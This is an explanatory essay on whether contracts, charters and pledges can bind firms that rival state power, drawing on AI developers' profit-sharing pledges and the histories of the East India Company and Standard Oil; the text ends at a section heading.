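# Whether legal commitments bind firms that come to rival state power

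## What makes a legal commitment binding

A commitment is an undertaking that limits what a firm may do later. Companies make commitments in contracts, charters, settlements with regulators and public promises, and courts and customers usually make companies keep them. This assumes that the state is stronger than the firm, which has not always been true. The East India Company, an English trading corporation founded in 1600, came to govern much of India with its own army. Whether commitments can bind a firm that powerful matters again for the promises made by developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them expect to become extraordinarily rich and powerful.

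A promise to share future wealth costs a firm little when it is made, but it falls due when the firm is richest and a government or court would find it hardest to make the firm pay. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested that AI firms promise in advance to donate a rising share of any profits that amount to a large fraction of world output. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its rival OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI-driven growth (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026).

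### Kinds of commitment and who can enforce them

A firm can bind itself in several legal forms, which differ most in who can sue the firm and who can release it from the commitment. The table shows the usual position in the United States and leaves out exceptions.

| Kind | Who can enforce it | Who can release the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract: a bargain with a named party | That party, and sometimes an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit | The same party |
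| Charter or charitable purpose: the aims in an organisation's founding documents | For a charity, the state attorney general; for a company, its directors and shareholders | Directors and shareholders, by amendment; a charity often needs a court or the attorney general to agree |
| Licence condition: a term of official permission to operate | The licensing authority, by fine, suspension or withdrawal | The licensing authority |
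| Settlement with a regulator: terms that end an investigation or lawsuit | The agency that signed, and a judge if a court adopted the terms as its own order | The agency or the court |
| Statute: a duty under general law | Whichever prosecutors, agencies or private plaintiffs the law names | The legislature |
| Voluntary pledge: a public promise with no other party to it | Usually nobody, though regulators or investors may sue over a misleading statement | The firm |

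Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The public cannot sue to enforce this duty. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for neglecting it.

Anthropic's fund gives outsiders no more power to hold the company to its promise. The company is setting it up as a limited-liability company that it wholly owns, so Anthropic is both the donor and the owner of the recipient. A charitable foundation has to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that a limited-liability company has no such duty and can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor they interviewed, described the announcement as "an intention to do things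 in the future rather than an act now".

Other recent promises are purely voluntary. Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). American courts do not generally enforce a bare promise of a gift like this one. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety that calls for internal controls and outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out within days. Three weeks later the leading companies were working on a national structure for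 governing themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

Even a proper contract binds a firm only as long as the other party refuses to sell it a release. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he does. The seller can then offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments merely move the negotiation somewhere else. A very rich firm can afford to negotiate there too and buy its release.

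### The enforcement chain

A commitment binds only if someone is able to complain, a court or regulator has authority, the order it issues is adequate, and there are both the means and the political will to carry it out. For example, if the boiler breaks down in January, a landlord's promise in the lease to keep the heating on is binding only if all five conditions are met.

- **Complaint.** The tenant's employer signed the lease. The tenant is cold but has no right to sue, and the employer has other things to do.
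- **Authority.** The tenant did sign, but the local tribunal hears only disputes about rent.
- **Order.** A judge takes the case and awards a small sum for discomfort, which leaves the boiler broken. The tenant needed specific performance, a court order to do what the landlord promised.
- **Means.** The judge orders the repair, but the landlord has no money left and the bailiffs find nothing to seize.
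- **Will.** The town council could mend the boiler and send the landlord the bill. He also houses most of the town's homeless families, and the council lets the matter drop.

The complaint can fail even earlier if nobody can tell whether the firm has broken its promise. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", where no one can measure compliance. He suggests basing the agreement on something visible, even if it is not quite what the parties care about. By that standard, a promise to transfer 5% of a company's shares is better than a promise of "public benefit", because others can check whether the transfer happened.

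Of the things that make a legal commitment binding, political will is the one lawyers can do least about. In 2023 a presidential order required American companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended with a change of administration (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), so no company had to break it or defeat it in court to be free of it.

### When breach pays

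Economists put the firm's choice as a comparison of costs. Suppose the firm cares only about money. It will perform only if

K ≤ p(K + L) + R

where K is the cost of performing, p the chance that someone makes it perform, L any extra penalty, and R the trade or reputation it loses by refusing. The left side is the price of keeping the promise. The right side is the expected price of breaking it: with probability p the firm ends up paying K anyway, with L on top, and it loses R whether or not a court ever acts. When the right side is smaller, the firm does better to break its word. That need not be what lawyers call an efficient breach, in which the firm gains more than the other side loses and could compensate it in full; here breach may pay only because the firm is likely to get away with it.

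Let K be 100. With no penalty and no loss of reputation, the condition becomes 100 ≤ 100p, so breach is profitable whenever p is below 1. The firm loses nothing by taking the chance, because the worst outcome is having to do late what it should have done on time. If p is 0.1 and there is still no loss of reputation, the firm performs only when 100 ≤ 0.1 × (100 + L), so the extra penalty L must be at least 900. In general, the smallest sufficient penalty is L = (K(1 − p) − R) / p, or zero if that is negative.

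| K | p | R | Smallest sufficient L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 99,000 |

Legal reasoning sometimes follows this logic. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. But courts keep L small. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the US Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensatory award, a ceiling that *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises as lacking a sound scientific basis. If compensation equals K and R is zero, a one-to-one ceiling makes breach profitable whenever p is below one half. Contract law is even more lenient. American courts rarely award punitive damages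 for breach of contract, and they tend to strike down clauses that fix a penalty far above the likely loss.

Compliance therefore depends largely on R. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets with no courts, so p is zero. They assumed that customers immediately tell one another about any cheating and never buy from the firm again. Even so, a firm selling at the ordinary competitive price will cheat, because it earns nothing extra by staying honest. A firm keeps its word only if the present value of its future profits above recoverable costs is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. At 5% interest, an extra profit of 5 a year for ever is worth 100, just enough to cover a K of 100.

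This result gives some reason to expect very profitable firms to keep their commitments, since they have more to lose. But it depends on customers being free to leave and caring whether the commitment is kept. Customers who receive a shoddy product have a reason to go elsewhere, but they don't have that reason when a firm breaks a commitment to share its profits with strangers, because their own product stays the same.

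As a firm grows more powerful, K rises and p falls. A promise of a tenth of profits costs 10 when profits are 100 and 1,000 when they are 10,000. p is roughly the chance that all five links of the enforcement chain hold. If each link holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, p is only about 0.59 to begin with, and a powerful firm can weaken several links together. In the last row of the table, K is ten times higher and p ten times lower than in the case where the penalty is 900, so the penalty has to be 110 times as large, or 99,000. No court is likely to order a penalty that large over a debt of 1,000. And if the sum would ruin a company on which the government relies, the government has a reason not to collect it.

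The formula leaves out much of how companies behave, including habit and conscience. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay surveyed business executives in the early 1960s and found that firms in long-term relationships rarely looked at the written contract. They performed to protect their reputations as good partners, as Choi and Baker (2015) recount in *Contract's Role in Relational Contract*. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty, but the laboratory subjects in *The Political Coase Theorem* cooperated more than theory predicted when they had little means of binding themselves, though they reached better outcomes when they had more means of doing so. Both omissions make the formula too pessimistic about whether firms will keep their commitments. However, Macaulay's executives expected to keep dealing with one another, and a firm that owes money to humanity at large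 has no such partner.

Because a company is made up of many people, a penalty that looks large enough may not deter those who make its decisions. Polinsky and Shavell observe that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees at fault. But divided management can make a commitment more binding, if directors or staff refuse to go along with a breach.

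### Four ways a firm can rival a state

How far p falls depends on the kind of power a firm has. *Economic size* is the most familiar kind and the easiest to exaggerate. The right measure to compare with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) is value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A shop that buys goods for 90 and sells them for 100 has added only 10. Stock-market value is also misleading, because it reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP counts one year's output. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI sought funding at about $1.4 trillion, but neither figure makes the company as large as a country with a GDP of that amount. Size does let a firm fund years of litigation and pay people who hold claims to release them.

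A firm with *armed or coercive force* can block enforcement, because a court's officers cannot seize what soldiers guard, but few modern companies have such force. A technology firm is more likely to resist enforcement through *control of something the state depends on*, which requires neither force nor great size. In September 2026 the US government opened an AI-powered website as the main entry point to federal services. If one supplier ran such a system and nobody else could quickly take over, an order to shut that supplier down would hurt the government that issued it.

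The last kind is *influence over officials*, through donations, lobbying, future jobs or expertise that the government lacks. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses such means to steer its own regulation away from the public interest. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its new fund for lobbying or political giving, but that limit doesn't cover the rest of the company's money.

These powers are relative to a particular government. A company may be weaker than its home state (the country where it is based) but still able to intimidate a host state (a foreign country where it operates).

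### The commitment problem

People who hear a firm's promise have to judge in advance whether the firm will keep it. If they expect the firm to have both the motive and the power to break the promise later, they will not believe it now. Because of this commitment problem, even a sincere promisor may not be believed. Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but both men know that once free, the prisoner will have every reason to talk. They may find no way to make the oath binding, even if they search desperately for one.

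People who want to be trusted therefore benefit from being open to compulsion. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, alongside the right to sue. Schelling explains it as the power to make a promise, because nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can force to repay. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, reached the same conclusion with a mathematical model of rulers who need followers. A leader answerable to no one can credibly promise rewards to only a few supporters, so he does better by organising them into a court that could remove him if he cheats them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* applies this reasoning to AI companies, arguing that even one that wants to develop the technology safely cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards unless someone outside can enforce them.

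*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes two broad ways to make such a promise believable. It considers a United States that AI has made militarily dominant and that wants to convince its adversaries it will not trample them. The United States can send costly signals, which reveal its intentions or change its incentives, or it can give what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible. For a firm, a foreclosure guarantee means outside enforcement by people or mechanisms that the firm cannot control, buy, outlast or replace.

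Anyone who wants such a guarantee has to get it early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a device for binding AI systems is most likely to work if humans set it up while they still have leverage. Likewise, a commitment is most likely to bind a company if it is secured while the company still needs investors, licences and public goodwill. The paper adds that the device must keep binding a party that may by then be able to outthink the people enforcing it, a difficulty that also applies to companies.

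## The East India Company in court and in Parliament, 1600–1874

The East India Company began weaker than the Crown. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter that gave them a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, initially for fifteen years. Later kings added powers that normally belong to governments, as *The East India Company and the Crown 1773-1858* (1969) sets out. In 1661 Charles II let the Company's governors judge anyone living under them. He gave it the island of Bombay in 1669 and let it coin money in 1677. From 1683 it could raise troops and impose martial law.

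In India the Company was still asking for favours. The Mughal Empire was the strongest power in South Asia, and its emperor turned down the trading privileges that the Company's first ambassador, Sir Thomas Roe, had come to negotiate. Davis (2022) recounts in *Empire in Equity* that Roe had to live in rooms "no bigger than ovens" and advised the Company to look for profit in "quiett trade". In the eighteenth century the empire broke up into provinces whose governors acted more or less as kings, and the Company's soldiers fought for some governors and against others. The soldiers won control of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the emperor made the Company *diwan* of Bengal, the officer who collected the province's taxes. Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, expected it to yield a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

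By 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the standing British Army, according to the historian William Dalrymple's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026). Gautam Mukunda's column in ThePrint, *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), gives a figure of some 260,000 but no date. Dalrymple also writes that the Company spent around £8.5 million a year in Britain at the end of the eighteenth century, a quarter of what the government spent, and that it had about three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. For much of the eighteenth century as few as 35 people staffed its London head office. The comparison with government spending exaggerates the Company's place in the British economy, because spending is not value added. Taxes paid for much of the army, and the Company could hardly have kept 200,000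 soldiers on trade alone.

As its wars went on, the Company came to treat its power to govern as a right of its own rather than a privilege on loan from Crown and Parliament. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces this change through the records of 16,740 meetings of managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

### Trader or sovereign: the Company in court

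Thomas Skinner, an English merchant, went to the East Indies in the 1650s, when the Company's monopoly had lapsed. He said he had bought an island from a local ruler and that the Company's agents then seized it, along with his warehouse, ship and goods. In 1666 he petitioned Charles II, who passed the case to the House of Lords. The Lords asked the judges what the ordinary courts could do about wrongs done "beyond the seas", as *Skinner versus The East India Company* (2011) relates. The judges thought Skinner could sue over the ship and goods but not the island. The Lords therefore heard the whole case themselves and awarded him £5,000.

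The Company turned to the House of Commons instead of paying. In its petition, reprinted in *Proceedings in Parliament (1668-81)*, it objected that the Lords had no power to try an original complaint against commoners and had refused it time to fetch witnesses from the Indies. These were respectable arguments, but the Company also pointed out that several members of the Commons belonged to it and stood to lose money. In the debate, transcribed by British History Online, Sir Robert Atkins argued that a levy on the Company would fall on each shareholder personally, so Skinner should have realized that he was suing members of Parliament. In May 1668 the Commons resolved that anyone who helped carry out the Lords' sentence would be "a betrayer of the rights and liberties of the commons of England".

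According to Paley's *Peers, Politics and the Price of Pepper* (2017), the dispute brought Parliament to a standstill and lasted nearly two years. It ended in February 1670, when Charles II had the government's records of the case erased and asked both Houses to erase theirs. Skinner had found a tribunal and won an adequate order, but he never collected his £5,000 because nobody could carry out the order without defying the Commons. Whether he deserved the money is less clear. Thorold Rogers, in *History of Chartered Trade Companies*, thought that the Company had unquestionably wronged him, though the Lords had no power to put it right. Paley examined Skinner's claims in detail and concluded that he was an unscrupulous opportunist.

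By the 1780s English judges were willing to hear commercial claims from India. In *Moodalay v Morton* (1785), merchants complained that the Company had leased them the right to supply Madras with tobacco and then ended the lease early. They asked the Court of Chancery, which heard matters where the common law gave no remedy, to make the Company disclose what had happened. The Company pleaded its sovereign power. The judge, Sir Lloyd Kenyon, was prepared to accept that it had such power, but said it could also make contracts in a civil capacity and had to answer for breaking them.

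The Nawab of the Carnatic, Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah, had a much larger claim. He had secured his rule over this region of south-eastern India with the Company's troops, and had borrowed heavily to pay for them. Davis cites an estimate that by 1766 almost every European in Madras had some connection with the Nawab's debts, and some of his best-known creditors sat in Parliament. In 1781, while he and the Company were at war with neighbouring Mysore, he assigned his revenues to the Company for the length of the war. When the war ended in 1784, the Company's governor in Madras kept the revenues. Ministers in London told the governor to give them back, according to *Representation and petition*, a document arguing that treaties with Indian rulers should be honoured. Two further agreements, in 1785 and 1787, left the accounts unsettled.

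The Nawab sued the Company in Chancery in 1791, claiming that it had collected more than he owed and asking for an account and payment of the balance. His lawyers presented the dispute as an ordinary case of debtor and creditor. They had a useful precedent in *Penn v Lord Baltimore* (1750), in which the same court had enforced an agreement about the border between Pennsylvania and Maryland, even though both sides governed colonies. The Company's lawyers answered that the Nawab and the Company were both sovereigns, that the 1781 agreement concerned war and peace, and that no English court could judge a treaty.

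Lord Chancellor Thurlow rejected this in 1791 because the Company had not properly set out its claim to be a sovereign. On the pleadings before him, Davis writes, the Company was "nothing but an artificial creature of the law of this country". The Company then filed a fuller answer, relying on the agreements of 1785 and 1787 to show that it had dealt with the Nawab as one ruler with another. By 1793 commissioners had replaced Thurlow. They dismissed the suit, holding that the agreement was "not mercantile in its nature, but political" and therefore outside the court's jurisdiction. The Nawab appealed to the Lords but died in 1795, before they decided the case. In 1801 the Company forced through a treaty that gave it the government of the whole Carnatic. The Nawab's descendants kept the title until the 1850s, when the Company announced that the treaty did not extend to the next heir. The partisan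 pamphlet *Highness Prince Azeem Jah* attacked that decision in 1859.

Together, the two Chancery cases made a company's liability depend on whether it had made its promise as a trader or as a government. This let the tobacco merchants sue the Company but barred the Nawab from doing so, even though the same London directors were responsible for both contracts. A promise about territory, taxes or war was likely to be worth far more than a tobacco lease, and it was also far more likely to count as political. The Company could escape the Nawab's claim without breaking the law or threatening a judge, simply by showing that it had become powerful enough to make treaties.

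Some judges tried to narrow the exception. Inagaki's *Law, Agency and Emergency in British Imperial Politics* examines how Indian merchants in Bombay challenged the Company's government in the King's Court there in the 1820s. In an 1826 case over property seized after a war, the Bombay judges held that the Company had to keep the terms it had proclaimed to a defeated enemy. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the empire, overturned the ruling in 1830, holding that the seizure was an act of war.

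Even where a court had authority, the Company could stop the court's officers by force. In 1779 the Supreme Court at Calcutta, which Parliament had set up six years earlier, sent a sheriff to arrest the landholder of Cossijurah over a debt. The Governor-General and his council sent troops to prevent the arrest. *The East India Company and the Crown 1773-1858* reports the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen's conclusion that military force had destroyed the court's jurisdiction outside Calcutta. Parliament then limited the court's powers instead of backing the court. An act of 1781 exempted the Governor-General and council from the court's jurisdiction for their public acts and removed tax collection from its jurisdiction.

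These immunities outlived the Company. When the Crown took over India in 1858, Parliament let people sue the new Secretary of State for India wherever they could previously have sued the Company, so judges still had to ask what the Company would have been liable for. In 1875 a Calcutta shopkeeper claimed that officials had withheld licences to sell drugs and liquor after he won them at a government auction and paid his deposit. In *Nobin Chunder Dey vs The Secretary Of State For India*, Garth dismissed the claim without deciding whether it was true, because only a sovereign can levy excise duties. The Madras tobacco merchants had got further with a rather similar complaint ninety years earlier. In London, also in 1875, creditors in *Doss v. Secretary of State for India in Council* tried to recover a loan made to the ruler of Oudh in 1794. They failed partly because the court treated the Company's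 1856 annexation of Oudh as a sovereign act that it could not review. The Indian government's liability still follows the Company's, as I-CONnect's *Crown Immunity After the End of Empire in Hong Kong and India* points out.

### Parliament's slow recovery of control

Parliament could put pressure on the Company in a way the courts could not, because the Company held its privileges only for limited terms. The charters of 1693 and 1694 allowed the Crown to revoke them on three years' notice, as Ilbert records in *The Government of India*. In 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless Parliament forbade it, but the Company told its agents to ignore the resolution.

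A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had spent tens of thousands of pounds on bribes while seeking its new charter. Parliament imprisoned Sir Thomas Cooke, the Company's former governor, and the Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, one of the king's chief ministers. A crucial witness fled, and the duke never stood trial. Dalrymple writes that the Company then used subtler methods, backing parliamentary candidates who favoured its policies.

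The scandal did help the Company's competitors. In 1698 a rival group of merchants offered the government a loan of £2 million and received the monopoly in return. The two companies later merged, and for most of the following century ministers used each renewal of the monopoly mainly to raise money.

| Year of renewal or grant | What the state obtained | Term ran until at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1698 | A £2 million loan from the rival company | 1711 |
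| 1707 | A further £1.2 million loan, as the companies merged | 1726 |
| 1730 | £200,000 and lower interest on the loans | 1766 |
| 1744 | A further £1 million loan | 1780 |
| 1793 | A promised £500,000 a year from Indian revenue | 1814 |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly of trade with India | 1834 |
| 1833 | An end to all the Company's trade | 1854 |

The loans to the government weakened Parliament's leverage over the Company. Under the act of 1698, Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying the £2 million loan, and by 1744 the loans totalled £4.2 million. A government that had already spent the money would find it expensive to end the monopoly.

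After the Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, ministers wanted a share. Lord Chatham, who led the government, believed that the Company had no right to govern territory and that the Crown should assert its own sovereignty, according to *The Supreme Court in Conflict*. His colleagues settled instead for a deal in 1767 that let the Company keep the revenues in return for paying the Treasury £400,000 a year. Shareholders had just voted themselves a 12.5% dividend, which Parliament capped at 10% within seven weeks. For about five years, the Company kept its promise to share the windfall with the public.

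**The crisis of 1772.** Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes; Mukunda says that it raised them. Dalrymple estimates that perhaps a fifth of the people died, and *The East India Company and the Crown 1773-1858* puts it at more than a third. In June 1772 a London banker who had speculated in Company stock fled, leaving debts of £550,000, and a financial panic followed. The Company was more than £1 million short of what it needed for the next three months. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million. Until the Company repaid the loan, the government gave up the £400,000 it was due each year and restricted the Company's dividends. Parliament also let the Company ship its unsold tea straight to America, which led to the protest in Boston harbour that December.

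The Company needed the money badly enough to accept the conditions Parliament set in the Regulating Act of 1773. The act created a Governor-General and a council of four at Calcutta, named the first holders of those posts and gave them some authority over the Company's other Indian governments. It also set up the Supreme Court, banned officials from taking presents and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue. The Commons separately resolved that territory acquired by treaty belonged by right to the state. Ministers could now read about much of what the Company was doing but could not easily change it. In 1782 the Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the first Governor-General. The directors were willing, but the shareholders overruled them and he stayed.

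**Fox's India Bill, 1783.** Charles James Fox, then Foreign Secretary, proposed handing the Company's government and property to seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned hard against the bill as an attack on chartered rights. Opponents also warned that Fox's friends would gain control of every well-paid job in India. The bill passed the Commons by two to one. George III then let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for it as his enemy, and the Lords rejected it. The king dismissed the government the next day.

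**Pitt's India Act, 1784.** William Pitt the Younger, the new Prime Minister, got most of the same control by letting the directors keep their trade and their power to appoint people. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, could now read and rewrite the Company's orders on war, government and revenue. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. This was the largest practical change of the period, since a minister could now tell the Company what to do. Ministers did not always use this power in the public interest. The act called for an inquiry into the Nawab of the Carnatic's debts, but the Board ordered their payment without one, and the MP Edmund Burke accused it of rewarding corrupt creditors who had political friends. The act also declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this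 nation", but over the next twenty years the Company conquered much of India under the Board's supervision, often with ministers' support.

**Hastings on trial, 1788–1795.** Hastings returned to England in 1785, and Burke led his impeachment for extortion and corruption in India. The trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788, with Thurlow presiding, and lasted seven years. The Lords acquitted Hastings of every charge, and the Company then granted him a pension of £4,000 a year. The trial made officials' conduct in India a subject of public debate in London, which may have deterred some of his successors. But Hastings was the only defendant, and even a conviction would have let the Company keep its gains and would have compensated nobody in India.

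**The charter acts of 1793, 1813 and 1833.** In the *East India Company Act 1793* Parliament renewed the Company's monopoly for twenty years from March 1794. The act required the Company to pay the Treasury £500,000 a year out of its Indian surplus, but wars soon consumed the surplus and the payments lapsed. By 1813 merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports were petitioning for access to the India trade. Parliament opened that trade to them but let the Company keep its monopoly of tea and the China trade, and affirmed the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories. The same act provided for at least 100,000 rupees a year for education in India, but no Indian student could sue for the money, and the Company left most of it unspent for a decade. In 1833 Parliament ended all the Company's trade. The Company went on governing India as a trustee for the Crown, and its shareholders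 received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5%, about £630,000 a year, paid from Indian taxes.

The 1853 renewal of the Company's charter had no fixed term, so Parliament could end the Company's rule at any time. Four years later a large part of the Company's Bengal army mutinied and a rebellion spread across northern India. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories, army and remaining powers to the Crown, and a Secretary of State answerable to Parliament replaced the directors and the Board of Control. The Company then did little more than pay dividends until Parliament bought out the shareholders at twice the face value of their stock and dissolved the Company in 1874.

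### Why the state won, and for whom

If control means that ministers could overrule the directors on war and taxation, Britain regained control of the Company in 1784, nineteen years after the Company began to collect Bengal's taxes. The usual measure, which Dalrymple uses, is the 85 years from the Regulating Act to the Crown takeover in 1858, and it makes the state look slower than it was. In *Government of India*, Ilbert describes the Company as sharing its sovereignty "in diminishing proportions" with the Crown from 1765 to 1858. By the time of the takeover, the Company had already lost its trade, its monopoly and most of its independence.

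Expiring charters kept the Company's monopoly from becoming permanent. Once a guaranteed term was over, Parliament could end the monopoly by giving three years' notice and repaying what it owed, so the directors had good reason to make an offer. But an expiry date only created an occasion to bargain, and what Parliament asked for depended on who was lobbying it at the time. In 1744 ministers needed a loan and got one, and in 1813 Parliament gave merchants the access to India they wanted. Many of the MPs setting the terms also had money at stake. Dalrymple says that about 40% of MPs held Company shares, while Mukunda says that in the 1770s nearly a quarter held its stock or were paid by it.

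The shortage of cash in 1772 probably did more to bind the Company than any charter. The Company then ruled Bengal and had a large army, but it could not pay its bills in London, so Lord North's government could impose conditions that the directors would otherwise have fought. A firm that rivaled a state and was consistently profitable would not give its government this opening.

The East India Company's army never protected it from Parliament because the Company was based in London. Its directors, its warehouses and many of its shareholders were within reach of British law, while its soldiers were months away by sea. Most of the soldiers were Indian, their officers were largely British subjects, and there is little reason to think they would have fought the Crown to protect the Company's dividends. The troops did win at Cossijurah, where they and the court's officers were in the same place.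 The Company was stronger than its host states, but it remained weaker than the British state even when its army was twice the size of Britain's.

Much of the political pressure on the Company came from rival merchants. They had the money to lobby and a direct interest in ending the monopoly, so they complained persistently, which famine victims in Bengal could not do. The merchants wanted a share of the trade and had no particular reason to care whether the Company kept its word to Indian rulers or spent its education money.

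The long effort to control the Company did little for the people it governed because Parliament enforced Britain's own interests in revenue, information, access to trade and eventually possession. Bengal's taxpayers had no vote in Parliament. The Nawab could afford some of the best lawyers in London and had agents lobbying Parliament, but he got neither a judgment nor a settlement of his accounts. After 1833, Indian taxpayers financed the dividends of the Company's shareholders. Dalrymple accepts that economic exploitation continued much as before under the Crown.

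### Dalrymple's comparison with technology companies

In his August 2026 *New York Times* essay, Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, argues that the largest technology companies have begun to take on the attributes of states and are in many ways as powerful as the Company at its height. Nvidia, which makes chips used for AI, has a market value of more than $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output. SpaceX launches about three-quarters of everything sent into orbit. In 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, declined to extend Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple compares this with the Company's directors deciding on war and peace from their London office. Technology companies also spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. He concludes that states can master corporations, as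 Britain did, but that America lacks "the political nerve".

Comparing Nvidia's stock-market value with Germany's economy greatly exaggerates the company's size. Starlink is a much better example, because Ukraine's army depended on a service that one foreign businessman could withhold, and Ukraine had no quick substitute. Still, the East India Company had more power over Bengal. It taxed people who had never agreed to buy anything from it, and it could imprison them. Dalrymple acknowledges that today's companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, but he gives too little weight to their inability to tax, since taxes paid for much of the Company's army.

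His account of how Britain won is also too simple. He says the events of 1857 and 1858 showed that "only robust legislation can tame corporations". By then Parliament had been legislating for decades, and had found the Company easiest to influence when its directors needed a loan or a new charter. Most large American technology companies need neither. The Company's directors faced a date after which the government could withdraw their monopoly on three years' notice. Directors of American corporations face no such date, because state law lets a corporation exist indefinitely. SpaceX is closer to the Company's position because it needs licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, but the government that issues the licences is also a customer that relies on the launches.

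In other respects modern governments are better placed than Parliament was. Dalrymple describes how China halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company valued at more than $310 billion, two days before trading was due to start in 2020, and then forced it to restructure. Nobody in eighteenth-century London could have stopped the Company so quickly. His American example is Anthropic, which refused a Pentagon demand to allow its AI models to be used for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The President told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk; Anthropic sued. Dalrymple offers this as proof that the American state still has the upper hand. The case also shows that a state strong enough to make a company keep its promises can press it to break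 them. As Dalrymple notes, the government was trying to remove limits a company had set, whereas Parliament in 1773 was trying to restrain a company's violence.

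## Standard Oil and the American states, 1882–1911

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine petroleum, which most buyers then burned in lamps. It grew by buying out competitors and getting secret freight discounts from the railroads. Montague, who studied the company in its heyday, put its share of the American oil business at 95% in 1878. Unlike the East India Company, Standard Oil had no army and governed no territory. It also faced dozens of state governments rather than one Parliament, each able to charter corporations and regulate business inside its own borders, and a federal government that had no general law against monopoly until 1890.

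### The trust agreement

State laws made it awkward to run one business across the country, because a corporation generally could not own shares in another without special permission. In January 1882 Rockefeller's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, got round this by having the shareholders of 39 companies and partnerships hand their shares to nine trustees in return for trust certificates. The trustees voted the shares, chose each company's directors, who could include themselves, and paid certificate holders from the pooled profits. An earlier, smaller trust already held more than $55 million of property by 1882, according to the federal court's 1909 opinion in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*.

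For six years hardly anyone outside the business knew the terms of the trust agreement. The journalist Ida Tarbell, a critic of Rockefeller whose father had been an independent oil producer, described how they became public in a chapter of her 1904 history of the company, available as The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*. A committee of the New York Senate obtained the document in February 1888. A committee of the House of Representatives then tried and failed to link the trust to particular restraints of trade. In 1887, for example, Standard had agreed with oil producers to limit crude output, but the Standard Oil Company of New York, not the trustees, had signed the contract.

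Rockefeller told the New York senators that the trust's property was worth at least $148 million. The federal government spent about $268 million that year, but a year's profit is a fairer comparison with a year's spending. According to accounts that emerged in later litigation, the trust made a profit of about $19 million in 1890, when the federal government spent $318 million and Ohio's state government spent well under $10 million. By 1906 the profit was $83 million, against federal spending of $570 million. Standard Oil's profit was thus much larger than the budget of Ohio, the first state to sue it, but remained far below federal spending. The 1906 profit was about 0.3% of national output, though the company's value added, which includes wages, would have been higher.

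### Ohio wins a judgment

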